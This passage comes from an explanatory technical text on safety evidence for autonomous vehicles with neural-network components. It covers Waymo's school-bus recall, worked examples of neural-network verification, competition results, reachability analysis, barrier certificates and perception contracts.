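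Parashar and Fan propose building scenarios from records of real crashes, using a language model to turn each written account into a simulation. Of 1,911 crashes with a usable account, they kept the 235 in which both vehicles were driving straight ahead or turning left or right, because other movements were harder to reproduce in their simulator. Real crash records can suggest conditions that existing tests miss, but the resulting tests may still differ a great deal from real traffic.

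### Waymo and the school buses

An earlier Waymo recall shows how a software change can make a good driving record obsolete. American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why some of its cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early. The cars had a function that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo states that this function did not cause cars to drive on early until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and needing to move.

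Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers traced the cause while investigating an increase in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

Kalra and Paddock's 12.5 years of failure-free driving assumed 100 cars. A fleet of 3,067 cars, driving day and night at the same speed, would cover that distance in about five months, but the recalled release was 11 weeks old when Waymo began to replace it. A large fleet can therefore collect enough miles for a useful limit on the failure rate only if the miles driven before an update are still evidence about the updated software. In this case, the earlier miles gave little evidence about the new behaviour around school buses.

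The recall filing does not give the number of school buses the cars met, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 12 citations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a Waymo executive as saying that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States. It also reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall. Dividing the Austin violations by the national encounters would greatly understate Austin's rate. If Austin had 5% of the encounters, its actual rate would be 20 times the result.

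The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit, and the investigators had not yet determined the cause. The system includes the remote assistant, so a simulation of the software alone would have left out a part that mattered in this incident.

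*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. If the cars met 2,000 school buses a week, 30 weeks without a citation would give 60,000 encounters and an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the violation rate. But the police do not learn of every violation, and the first known incident led to no citation. If only one violation in five led to a citation, the limit would be 1 in 4,000. Any encounters before the latest relevant software change would also have to be excluded.

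## What formal verification can prove about a learned component

Formal verification can rule out rare failures that testing can miss, because a proof covers every input in a defined set, even those that rarely occur. The analyst must define both the set and the property mathematically.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of units that apply a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such units, an input x between −1 and 1, and the output

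y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The analyst wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. For a network with thousands of units there is no such shortcut, so verification programs use bound propagation. They start from the range of the input and calculate, layer by layer, limits that must contain each unit's output.

In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, bound propagation gives every unit a range of its own. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, a computed set that contains all possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the separate ranges no longer show that both units share one input. The property is true, but the program can't prove it this way. It can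 if it splits the input range at 0:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The two halves cover every x, and y stays at or below 1 in both, which proves the property.

### Straight lines instead of ranges

CROWN bounds each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining the two ends of its graph, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proof needs no split because both bounds are expressed in terms of the shared input x.

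Linear bounds can also be too loose to prove a true property. The network z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns x. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that, for x between −1 and 1, the output exceeds the input by at most 0.4. The program needs an upper line for ReLU(x), which is (x + 1)/2, and a lower line for ReLU(−x), for which the best choice is −x/2. Together they give z ≤ x + 0.5, which is too weak to prove the 0.4 limit. If the program splits the range at 0, each unit is linear on each half, so the bounds become exact and the proof succeeds.

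Branch and bound automates this. The program calculates bounds for the whole set. If the bounds prove the property, it discards the set. Otherwise, it splits the set and repeats the calculation on each part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a widely used program that can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics card.

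Splitting the input ranges is practical for a network with five inputs, but halving each range just once for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph would give 2³⁰⁷² parts. For larger networks, programs therefore often split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off. A network with 300 units still has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, but with good bounds a program can settle huge groups of them at once.

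A third approach translates the network into constraints and passes them to a general-purpose solver, which searches for a counterexample. For the first network, a counterexample would be an x between −1 and 1 with y above 1.5. If only one unit is on, y equals x or −x, so it is at most 1. If both are on or both are off, y is 0. Since y never exceeds 1.5, the property holds. Li, Zhong and colleagues write that such methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics cards. Some programs combine the approaches, for example by using a solver on the smaller networks after bound propagation has narrowed the ranges.

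### Proved, violated or undecided

A verification program can return three results, and the analyst should record them separately:

| Result | What the program has | What the analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Bounds that exclude a violation everywhere in the set | The property holds for every input in the set |
| Violated | One input that breaks the property | The network makes this error, as anyone can check by running it |
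| Undecided | Bounds that are too loose, or no time left | Nothing either way |

A violation found in the network alone is a component error, not yet a failure of the car.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers compare these programs every year in a competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of seven programs. α,β-CROWN won, and these are some of its results:

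| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Sorts small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
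| Sorts small images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifies large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

ACAS Xu, long the standard example, is no longer a challenge for formal verification. In the original work, some proofs took days or never finished. Three programs now solve all 186 tasks with a time limit of under two minutes per task.

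The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The program solved all 18 tasks for the largest network but left 75 open for one of the smallest, a transformer, which contains more complicated operations than ReLU. The set of inputs also matters. The tasks for the largest network allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The transformer's tasks allowed every pixel to change, but only by 1/255 of the brightness range. For several image tasks, the researchers who set them had removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the shares in the table would probably be higher for ordinary photographs.

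The competition counts a task as solved whether the tool proves the property or shows that it is violated. α,β-CROWN solved 96% of the traffic-sign tasks by finding 43 counterexamples, and it proved none of the properties. In the main part of the competition it solved 2,575 of 2,699 tasks (95%), but 1,080 of those tasks concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

Verification programs can also have bugs. One set of 50 tasks contained only false properties, with counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, returned "proved" for 12 of them and CORA for 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed this set, so the comparison may favour its own program, but that does not excuse the other programs' wrong verdicts. Under one of the two scoring rules, those verdicts earned points.

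Some "proved" verdicts also come from methods with weaker guarantees. For the 100-class images, the program NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's "proved" verdicts must be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues explain that NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may account for the errors. An analyst should therefore check which method produced a proof and repeat important proofs with a second program.

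### From one decision to a whole drive

A proof about single outputs doesn't cover a drive, in which each output changes the next input. Reachability analysis means computing a set that contains every state the system can reach in a given time. For a network that controls a car, it works as follows:

1. The analyst describes the possible starting states, such as ranges for position and speed.
2. The program uses bound propagation to enclose every command that the network could give in those states.
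3. From the equations of motion, it calculates a set that contains every state the car could pass through before the network's next command.
4. If this set contains no unsafe state, the program takes the states possible at the end of the step as the new starting set and returns to step 2, until the time is up.

The over-approximation from one step is the starting point for the next, so it can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the lane's centre and must stay within 1.2 m. If x is its distance from the centre, its controller shifts it by −x/2 once a second, halving the distance each time.

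Interval arithmetic treats x and the shift as unrelated. With x between −1 and 1 and the shift between −0.5 and 0.5, the new position lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This includes the impossible case of a car at 1 m that steers further outwards. Linear bounds keep the relation, here with an assumed error of up to 0.05 m in each step:

| Time | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
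| Start | ±1 m | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 s | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m | ±0.55 m |
| 2 s | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m | ±0.33 m |
| 5 s | ±0.03 m | ±7.59 m | ±0.13 m |

With intervals, the result is undecided after one second, although the car is safe. Splitting the starting range into 20 strips of 0.1 m extends the proof to seven seconds, but not to eight. Splitting each of 12 state variables into 20 strips would give about 4 × 10¹⁵ boxes.

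The leading programs therefore use shapes that preserve relations between variables. A zonotope represents each quantity in terms of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If the car's position is a, the shift is −0.5a and their sum is exactly 0.5a. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent curved relations. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use polynomials with an error range.

If the computed set touches an unsafe state, the result is undecided, because a real run might never reach that state. To show a violation, the program needs an actual run that reaches an unsafe state. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report that CORA first simulates random runs and, if one breaks the requirement, recalculates that run with reachability analysis because simulation alone is not rigorous.

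Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, another method, works backwards from failure. For every state, it calculates how close the system could come to failure under the worst disturbances. The result resembles a robustness value for the worst possible run, and states with a positive value are safe. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prefer this method because it aims to find the exact set of unsafe starting states instead of a loose enclosure. However, the usual calculation runs on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and 12 need 10²⁴.

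### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed period, such as five seconds. A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the car step by step. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- No step can take the system from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

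For the lane-keeping car, B = |x| − 1 works. The car starts within 1 m of the centre, so B is at most 0. An unsafe position is more than 1.2 m away, so B is above 0.2. If the car is within 1 m of the centre, its next position is within 0.55 m, even with the error of 0.05 m in each step, so B stays below 0. The car therefore never reaches an unsafe position.

Lin and colleagues object that barrier functions are hard to construct, and that for some methods a suitable function may not exist if the sensor error is too large. But a failed candidate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. If the car starts within 0.05 m of the centre, the analogous choice B = |x| − 0.05 fails because one step can take the car to 0.075 m, even though the car never strays more than 0.1 m from the centre.

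Researchers now often train a second network to serve as the barrier, then use a verification program to check the conditions over the whole set of states. The 2025 competition included 12 tasks of this general kind, for systems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six certificates correct and found a counterexample to each of the other six.

### How large the closed-loop proofs are

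Closed-loop verification has its own annual comparison, ARCH-COMP. Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026 researchers applied four programs to the same 12 tasks as the year before. In one task, a network controls a car's acceleration on a motorway. The car is following another at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind, when the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s, or about 52 m at the initial speed.

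The network makes 50 decisions in that time. It has five layers of 20 units and receives speeds and distances as numbers. Another task uses a network with a single layer of 500 units to steer a simple vehicle, and a third uses nine small networks to advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. None of the three tasks uses a camera, so a proof for the motorway task assumes that something else measures the gap correctly.

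Even small networks can be hard to verify in a closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a new branch-and-bound program, CLIPPER, on the 12 tasks from 2025. CLIPPER solved two that CORA left undecided, an aeroplane task with 12 state variables and a vehicle attitude-control task with six. A third program, immrax, also solved both but took four to six times as long. CORA was faster on some of the other tasks, so no program was best on every task.

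The comparison treats time as a series of separate steps. As with the recorded gaps between cars, a proof about the moments when the program checks the state doesn't cover what happens between them. An analyst who needs the car to be safe throughout has to use a continuous-time method, and *Closing the Loop* warns that a program may perform differently in continuous time.

### Someone has to write the property down

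A proof covers only what the analyst specified. If she proves that the planner brakes for every pedestrian the detector reports, the planner may still fail to brake for pedestrians the detector misses.

Some properties are also hard to express. The competition's standard format doesn't support trigonometric functions, so researchers checking a neural network for power grids built the physical equations into the network as additional layers. Another team also added layers to its network because its property compared the output with the input.

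Verification researchers have responded with more convenient specification languages. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists Vehicle and CAISAR, and α,β-CROWN now accepts conditions written in a few lines of Python. These tools make it easier to state a requirement correctly, but the analyst still has to decide what to require. She can start from the unsafe control actions identified in her STPA.

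### No formula for a pedestrian

A list of ranges can define the set of inputs to a controller that receives speeds and distances, but not the set of all images of pedestrians. Researchers have instead used several smaller sets of images, each of which omits some images of pedestrians.

The most common replacement is a photograph with small changes. In one competition task, the camera could move by 0.00001 m or turn by 0.00025°. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.00001 m in less than a millionth of a second, so an analyst would need an enormous number of proofs over ranges this small to cover one approach to a pedestrian.

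Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, use more realistic changes. Their network, with about 657,000 parameters, locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane so that another program can calculate the aeroplane's position relative to the camera. They pasted people and vehicles into photographs, then tried to prove that the points stay accurate enough for every mixture of the original and the altered images. For comparison, they ran the network on 100 random mixtures in each case. The loosest tolerance allowed errors of 10° in rotation and 4 to 20 m in position, and they scaled the others down from it:

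| Tolerance | One object beside the aeroplane: passed 100 samples | Proved | Four objects overlapping the aeroplane: passed 100 samples | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 of 200 | 199 | 126 of 126 | 65 |
| Half | 198 of 198 | 196 | 126 of 126 | 59 |
| One fifth | 190 of 190 | 136 | 105 of 115 | 24 |
| One tenth | 86 of 97 | 10 | 36 of 53 | 1 |

Luo and Liu attribute the gap between testing and proof to over-approximation. That is plausible, but 100 passing samples are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, so some undecided cases may contain real errors that the samples missed.

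The mixtures also differ from the images a camera would take. An image halfway between one with a person on the left and one with the person on the right shows two half-transparent people rather than one person in the middle. For changes in overall light, Luo and Liu varied the brightness by at most 2 steps out of 255, which is much less than the change at dusk.

A third replacement is a network that generates images. In another set of competition tasks, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verification program has to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance or find a violation. The combined network has only five inputs, so the set of inputs is easy to describe. Three programs solved all 21 tasks, proving the property in nine and finding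 violations in 12. The proofs apply only to images that the first network can generate, which may not include an image of a real pedestrian in front of a striped wall.

Lin and colleagues replace the images with an assumption that the perception system's estimate differs from the true state by no more than a stated amount. They then prove safety for the worst errors within that limit. They argue that the limit can always be made wide enough to include every error that occurs in use. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, the error is so large that hardly any car could be proved safe under a limit that includes it. The method also can't prove that real errors stay within the limit, so the analyst has to support the limit with tests, which is the idea behind perception contracts.

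### When the car differs from its model

A closed-loop proof applies to a model's equations, which the real car may not follow. If the car brakes at 5.4 m/s² instead of the model's 6 m/s², as in the earlier track test, the proof is still mathematically correct, but its guarantee does not apply to the car.

The standard response is to include the error in the proof. Lin and colleagues treat the mismatch between model and vehicle as a disturbance that stays within stated limits but may take its worst value at any moment. For the car, the analyst could allow any braking rate of 5 m/s² or more, which raises the worst-case stopping distance to 22.5 m and extends the proof to the measured car.

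Wider error limits make the proof more useful, but also harder to obtain because they enlarge the reachable set at every step. One ARCH-COMP task limits the error in the vehicle's acceleration to 0.0001 m/s², thousands of times smaller than the 0.6 m/s² difference between this car and its model. A program that solves that task might well fail to reach a verdict on the same vehicle under realistic limits. Track tests can show how wide the limits need to be, and a monitor can warn if the car exceeds them in use.

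### Networks beyond the tools

VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, is evidence that verification programs can handle large networks, but it only classifies images. A detector must also locate each object, and the one used in the verification competition was much smaller. It was a simplified version of YOLO for images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of its 72 properties, each of which required only that at least one box still identify the object after small changes to the image.

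Developers can train networks to be easier to verify by penalising loose bounds as well as wrong answers, so that the finished network's output varies less between similar inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe similar training for controllers together with their certificates. One competition task mixed ordinary networks with networks trained to be easier to verify, with sizes from 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 131 of the task's 180 properties and proved only 22. These totals cover both kinds of network, so they do not show how much the training helped.

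The other option is to accept something weaker than a proof, such as the probabilistic guarantees NNV gives for large networks. That may be reasonable, but such a guarantee should be grouped with the test results, and the way its samples were drawn needs the same scrutiny.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from identical weights.

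In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof with a very small margin could fail in the same way, so the analyst should ask for one that leaves room for rounding. If the output must stay below 1.5, a proved limit of 1.4 is safer than one of 1.499999.

Some verification programs account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, state that its bounds remain valid for rounded arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* also lists tools for networks whose weights are coarsely rounded to suit small processors. It includes general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, that researchers have applied to networks. To rule out errors in the verification program itself, researchers are developing programs that write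 out each proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The competition's organisers want to make such proofs compulsory eventually.

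## Using tests and proofs on the same system

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) reports both tests and formal verification of the same four networks, so it shows how well a network's verification results predict the car's behavior in a simulator.

### Four steering networks, driven and verified

The four networks steer a car in CARLA from camera images at a constant 8.9 m/s. Two drive on a highway and two on a city road with tighter bends. For each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun. All four are small, with about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLU units, because bound propagation takes longer on larger networks.

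At each recorded position along the road, Ghalan and colleagues rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. They then blended the two, so that each pixel became

clear + s × (degraded − clear)

with a strength s between 0 and 1. A verification program calculated how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image at any strength. The program therefore had to deal with one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of unknown pixels.

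The car has 0.668 m to spare on either side of its lane. A constant steering error δ moves it sideways by v²T²δ/(2L) in T seconds, where L is the distance between the axles (3.005 m). With T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84° uses up this margin. Ghalan and colleagues certified a network for a condition if the network's average error over the route could not exceed 0.84°, even if the condition's strength differed at every position.

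The table leaves out clear conditions, in which there is nothing to blend:

| Road | Network learned from | Condition | Three drives | Furthest from the lane's centre | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Passed | 0.40 m | Certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | | Not certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | | Not certified |
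| Highway | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.11 m | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Night | Passed | 0.26 m | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.16 m | Certified |
| City road | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | | Not certified |
| City road | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | | Not certified |
| City road | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | | Not certified |
| City road | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.59 m | Not certified |
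| City road | All four | Night | Passed | 0.30 m | Not certified |
| City road | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.67 m | Certified |

Ten of the 12 verdicts match the drives, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The much simpler prediction that a network succeeds in the conditions it was trained on and fails in all others would have been right 11 times. Six of the passes were also certain in advance, because Ghalan and colleagues verified the networks trained on all four conditions only after those networks had driven successfully.

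The two mismatches don't show that the calculation was wrong. In both, the average stayed within the limit at every strength when that strength was applied to the whole road. It exceeded the limit, by 18% in fog and 21% at night, only when the strength changed from one position to the next in the most harmful way. A drive through uniform fog can't test such variation, and real fog is unlikely to change in that pattern every 14 m.

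Ghalan and colleagues stress how many cases one calculation covers. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, which they call impossible to sample. However, testing can find the worst combination by running the network on only 1,330 blended images, because the average error is largest when the error at each position is largest, and each of those errors depends only on the strength at that position. The proof also covers the strengths between the ten tested.

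### Failures between the test cases

The study's title refers to two results on the city road. The network trained only on clear images left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. It drove these laps with each effect at full strength, yet its computed average error at that strength was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at 0.60 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

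The drives don't support this conclusion. The car left the lane in fully rendered fog and never drove in the 41% blend, so an excessive error in that blend can't be the reason. Reportedly, no single strength of low sun exceeded the limit on the highway either, although the car also left its lane there when using the network trained on clear images. For the conditions in which the car drove, the calculation therefore missed three of the five failures.

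A likely reason is that the calculation averages the steering error over the whole route, while an error lasting 1.85 s, in which the car travels 16.5 m, can push it out of its lane. If the steering were wrong by three times the limit to the left on one half of the route and by the same amount to the right on the other half, the average would be zero. Ghalan and colleagues had tried using the worst image instead, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over two or three seconds of driving might work better, though it would need positions less than 14 m apart.

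The calculation also uses images from fixed positions, so it leaves out the images the camera would record after the car has drifted. It allots the whole 0.668 m to the effect of fog or darkness, although the network trained on all four conditions already strayed by 0.40 m on the clear city road. The same network was certified in low sun, but with no margin left.

The result for fog also depends on the 1.85 s, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted to highway drives. They show that the highway verdicts would stay the same even if this value changed considerably. On the city road, shortening the 1.85 s by one or two hundredths of a second would have brought the 1.01 below the limit, and no single strength of fog would then have exceeded the limit.

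Finally, blending a clear image with a foggy one leaves distant objects far more visible than thinner fog would. Suppose thick fog lets through 50% of the light from a lane marking 10 m away and 3% from one 50 m away. Fog of half the density would let through 71% and 18%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images keeps 75% and 52%. Ghalan and colleagues had also tried a standard fog formula, but the network reacted much more strongly to it than to CARLA's own fog.

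The computed peaks can still suggest tests. An analyst could render fog at several intermediate densities and drive the car through each. If the car leaves its lane sooner in medium fog than in thick fog, the calculation will have helped reveal a weakness that a test in thick fog alone would have missed. Each calculation takes a few minutes, about as long as driving one of the 12 cases.

### Testing only where the detector matters

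The steering study treated every position on the road alike. An analyst can save effort by first finding where a component error could cause a failure. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) do this in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* by replacing the learned component once with a perfect version and once with one that is always wrong.

Suppose the car from the braking example also has a radar that reliably detects pedestrians up to 20 m away. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s:

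| Speed | Pedestrian's distance | With a perfect detector | With a detector that always misses her | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 25 m | Stops | Stops, because of the radar | The detector makes no difference |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | Hits her | Hits her | The speed is too high |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | Stops | Hits her | The detector decides the outcome |

Only the last kind of scenario requires images. Up to 13.8 m/s the radar alone is enough, so the analyst can leave out all lower speeds. The method has four steps:

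1. The simulator runs with both replacements over all speeds and distances. This is quick because it doesn't have to draw images.
2. The analyst keeps the scenarios that pass with the perfect version and fail with the wrong one.
3. She generates images only for these scenarios, varying a few properties such as position and brightness, and looks for component errors.
4. She runs the complete system on the images that produced errors and calculates the robustness values.

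Dreossi and colleagues applied this to a model of an emergency braking system, which relied on its camera only for obstacles beyond the radar's 30 m range. The learned component was AlexNet, an image classifier. On 1,000 generated images of a car on a desert road, it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Errors on such images had very different consequences in the closed loop:

| Speed | Distance of the obstacle | Robustness value |
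|---|---|---|
| 11.2 m/s | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 12.1 m/s | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 13.9 m/s | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 10.7 m/s | 35 m | +7.40 |
| 11.2 m/s | 45 m | +7.67 |
| 12.5 m/s | 50 m | +9.93 |

At 11.2 m/s, an obstacle 40 m away led to a collision and one 45 m away did not, so the analyst can't skip the fourth step by inferring the outcome from a similar scenario. Dreossi and colleagues confirmed that the component errors caused the collisions. When they moved the obstacle in the third scenario to the side of the road, where the classifier recognised it, the robustness value rose from −24.38 to +12.41.

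The method assumes that the always-wrong version is the worst possible one, which it may not be. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner still relies on the radar, but if the detector reports her in the next lane, the planner might disregard the radar. The search by Sharifi and colleagues over invented detector outputs avoids this assumption but has many more dimensions. The generated images also have to match the simulated scene, and in this experiment a person set this relation by hand.

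Dreossi and colleagues' procedure is still a search. They state that correctness cannot be expected to be proved for models as complex as theirs, although the procedure would become a proof if a program could verify the remaining scenarios. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses proof to narrow the search. It calculates bounds on the robustness value for whole groups of control decisions, discards every group that must satisfy the requirement, and searches only the others. On models of a water tank and an engine, this made the search up to 98% faster. However, the software under test was ordinary control code, and the neural network only imitated the physical process, so the result may not carry over to a learned component.

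### Measured error rates in a model of the whole system

The makers may also want to know how likely a failure is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. The TaxiNet network estimates from each camera image how far the aeroplane is from the line and which way it points. The system fails if the aeroplane gets more than 8 m from the line or turns by more than 35°.

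They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one heading with another:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with this table and a similar one for position, then combined the tables with simple models of the controller and the aeroplane's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to every other. The program PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps.

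Readers can check the first two steps by hand. The aeroplane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With the published figures, the controller wrongly turns right in 26.6% of cases, mostly because TaxiNet reads the heading as left. The aeroplane is then to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, TaxiNet's next outputs make the controller turn right again in 3.7% of cases, which counts as exceeding 35° in the model. The probability of this failure within two decisions is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

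PRISM takes less than 0.1 s for 30 steps. The size of the tables depends on the number of possible outputs, not the size of the network, so the method would work just as well for a network with billions of weights. The tables also don't require access to the weights.

But the percentages are estimates. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so this error has a probability of zero in the model, although by the earlier formula for tests with no failures it could be up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they could do so for only four steps within two hours, and they left out the errors they had never observed.

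The model also assumes that the images represent real use and that each error is independent of the previous one, given the aeroplane's position and heading. Real errors often persist because the light stays the same. Suppose a network misreads 2% of images in daylight and 40% at dusk, a tenth of drives are at dusk, and three misreadings in a row cause a failure. Averaged over all drives, the network misreads 5.8% of images, so the model gives 0.058³, or about 0.02%, for three in a row. Calculating the two conditions separately gives 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.4³, or 0.64%, which is more than 30 times as high.

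*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses a separate table for each environmental condition. This corrects the error in the example, but the same thing, such as a patch of oil on the tarmac, may still affect successive images within one condition.

The same assumption affects the safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. The safeguard checks TaxiNet's internal values for patterns that often accompany errors, and takes another image if it finds such a pattern. About 82% of images pass the check, and TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. After ten rejected images in a row, the system aborts. If the images were independent, this would happen in about 3 of 100 million attempts. But a shadow that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too, so the system would abort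 far more often.

### Proving the controller safe for bounded errors

A perception contract states which outputs the learned component may give in each situation. It lets the analyst prove something about the rest of the car without a mathematical description of all possible images. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions, which apply to a set of safe states and a stated range of environments:

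- **Conformance:** in every safe state and every environment in the range, the component's output is one that the contract allows.
- **Correctness:** from every safe state, every output that the contract allows leads the controller to another safe state.

The analyst proves correctness from the equations for the controller and the car. Conformance concerns the network and the images, so she can only check it on data.

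For the pedestrian 30 m ahead, the contract could require the detector to report her within 0.45 s. The analyst then has to prove that the car always stops in time if the detector meets this contract. The proof assumes braking at 6 m/s² or more, a brake delay of at most 0.3 s, and a planner that keeps braking once it has started. Under these assumptions, 0.45 s is the longest detection delay that still guarantees a stop in time at 15 m/s. At lower speeds the car travels less far before the report, during the brake delay and while braking, so the proof covers every speed up to 15 m/s.

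Next she tests the detector on 2,995 independent approaches drawn from the operational profile. If it reports the pedestrian in time in all of them, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it breaks the contract in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. She could get the same limit from 2,995 closed-loop runs, but with the contract she can use recordings with real images, and the results still hold if the makers change the planner, as long as the new planner passes the same proof.

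If the tester chose the 0.45 s limit because it was the longest delay in her recordings, she needs new recordings to test it, just as she needs new runs to confirm a failure region. If the detector breaks the contract mainly at dusk, the makers can write a second contract for dusk with a lower speed limit. At 13 m/s the car can tolerate a delay of 0.92 s, about twice the original limit.

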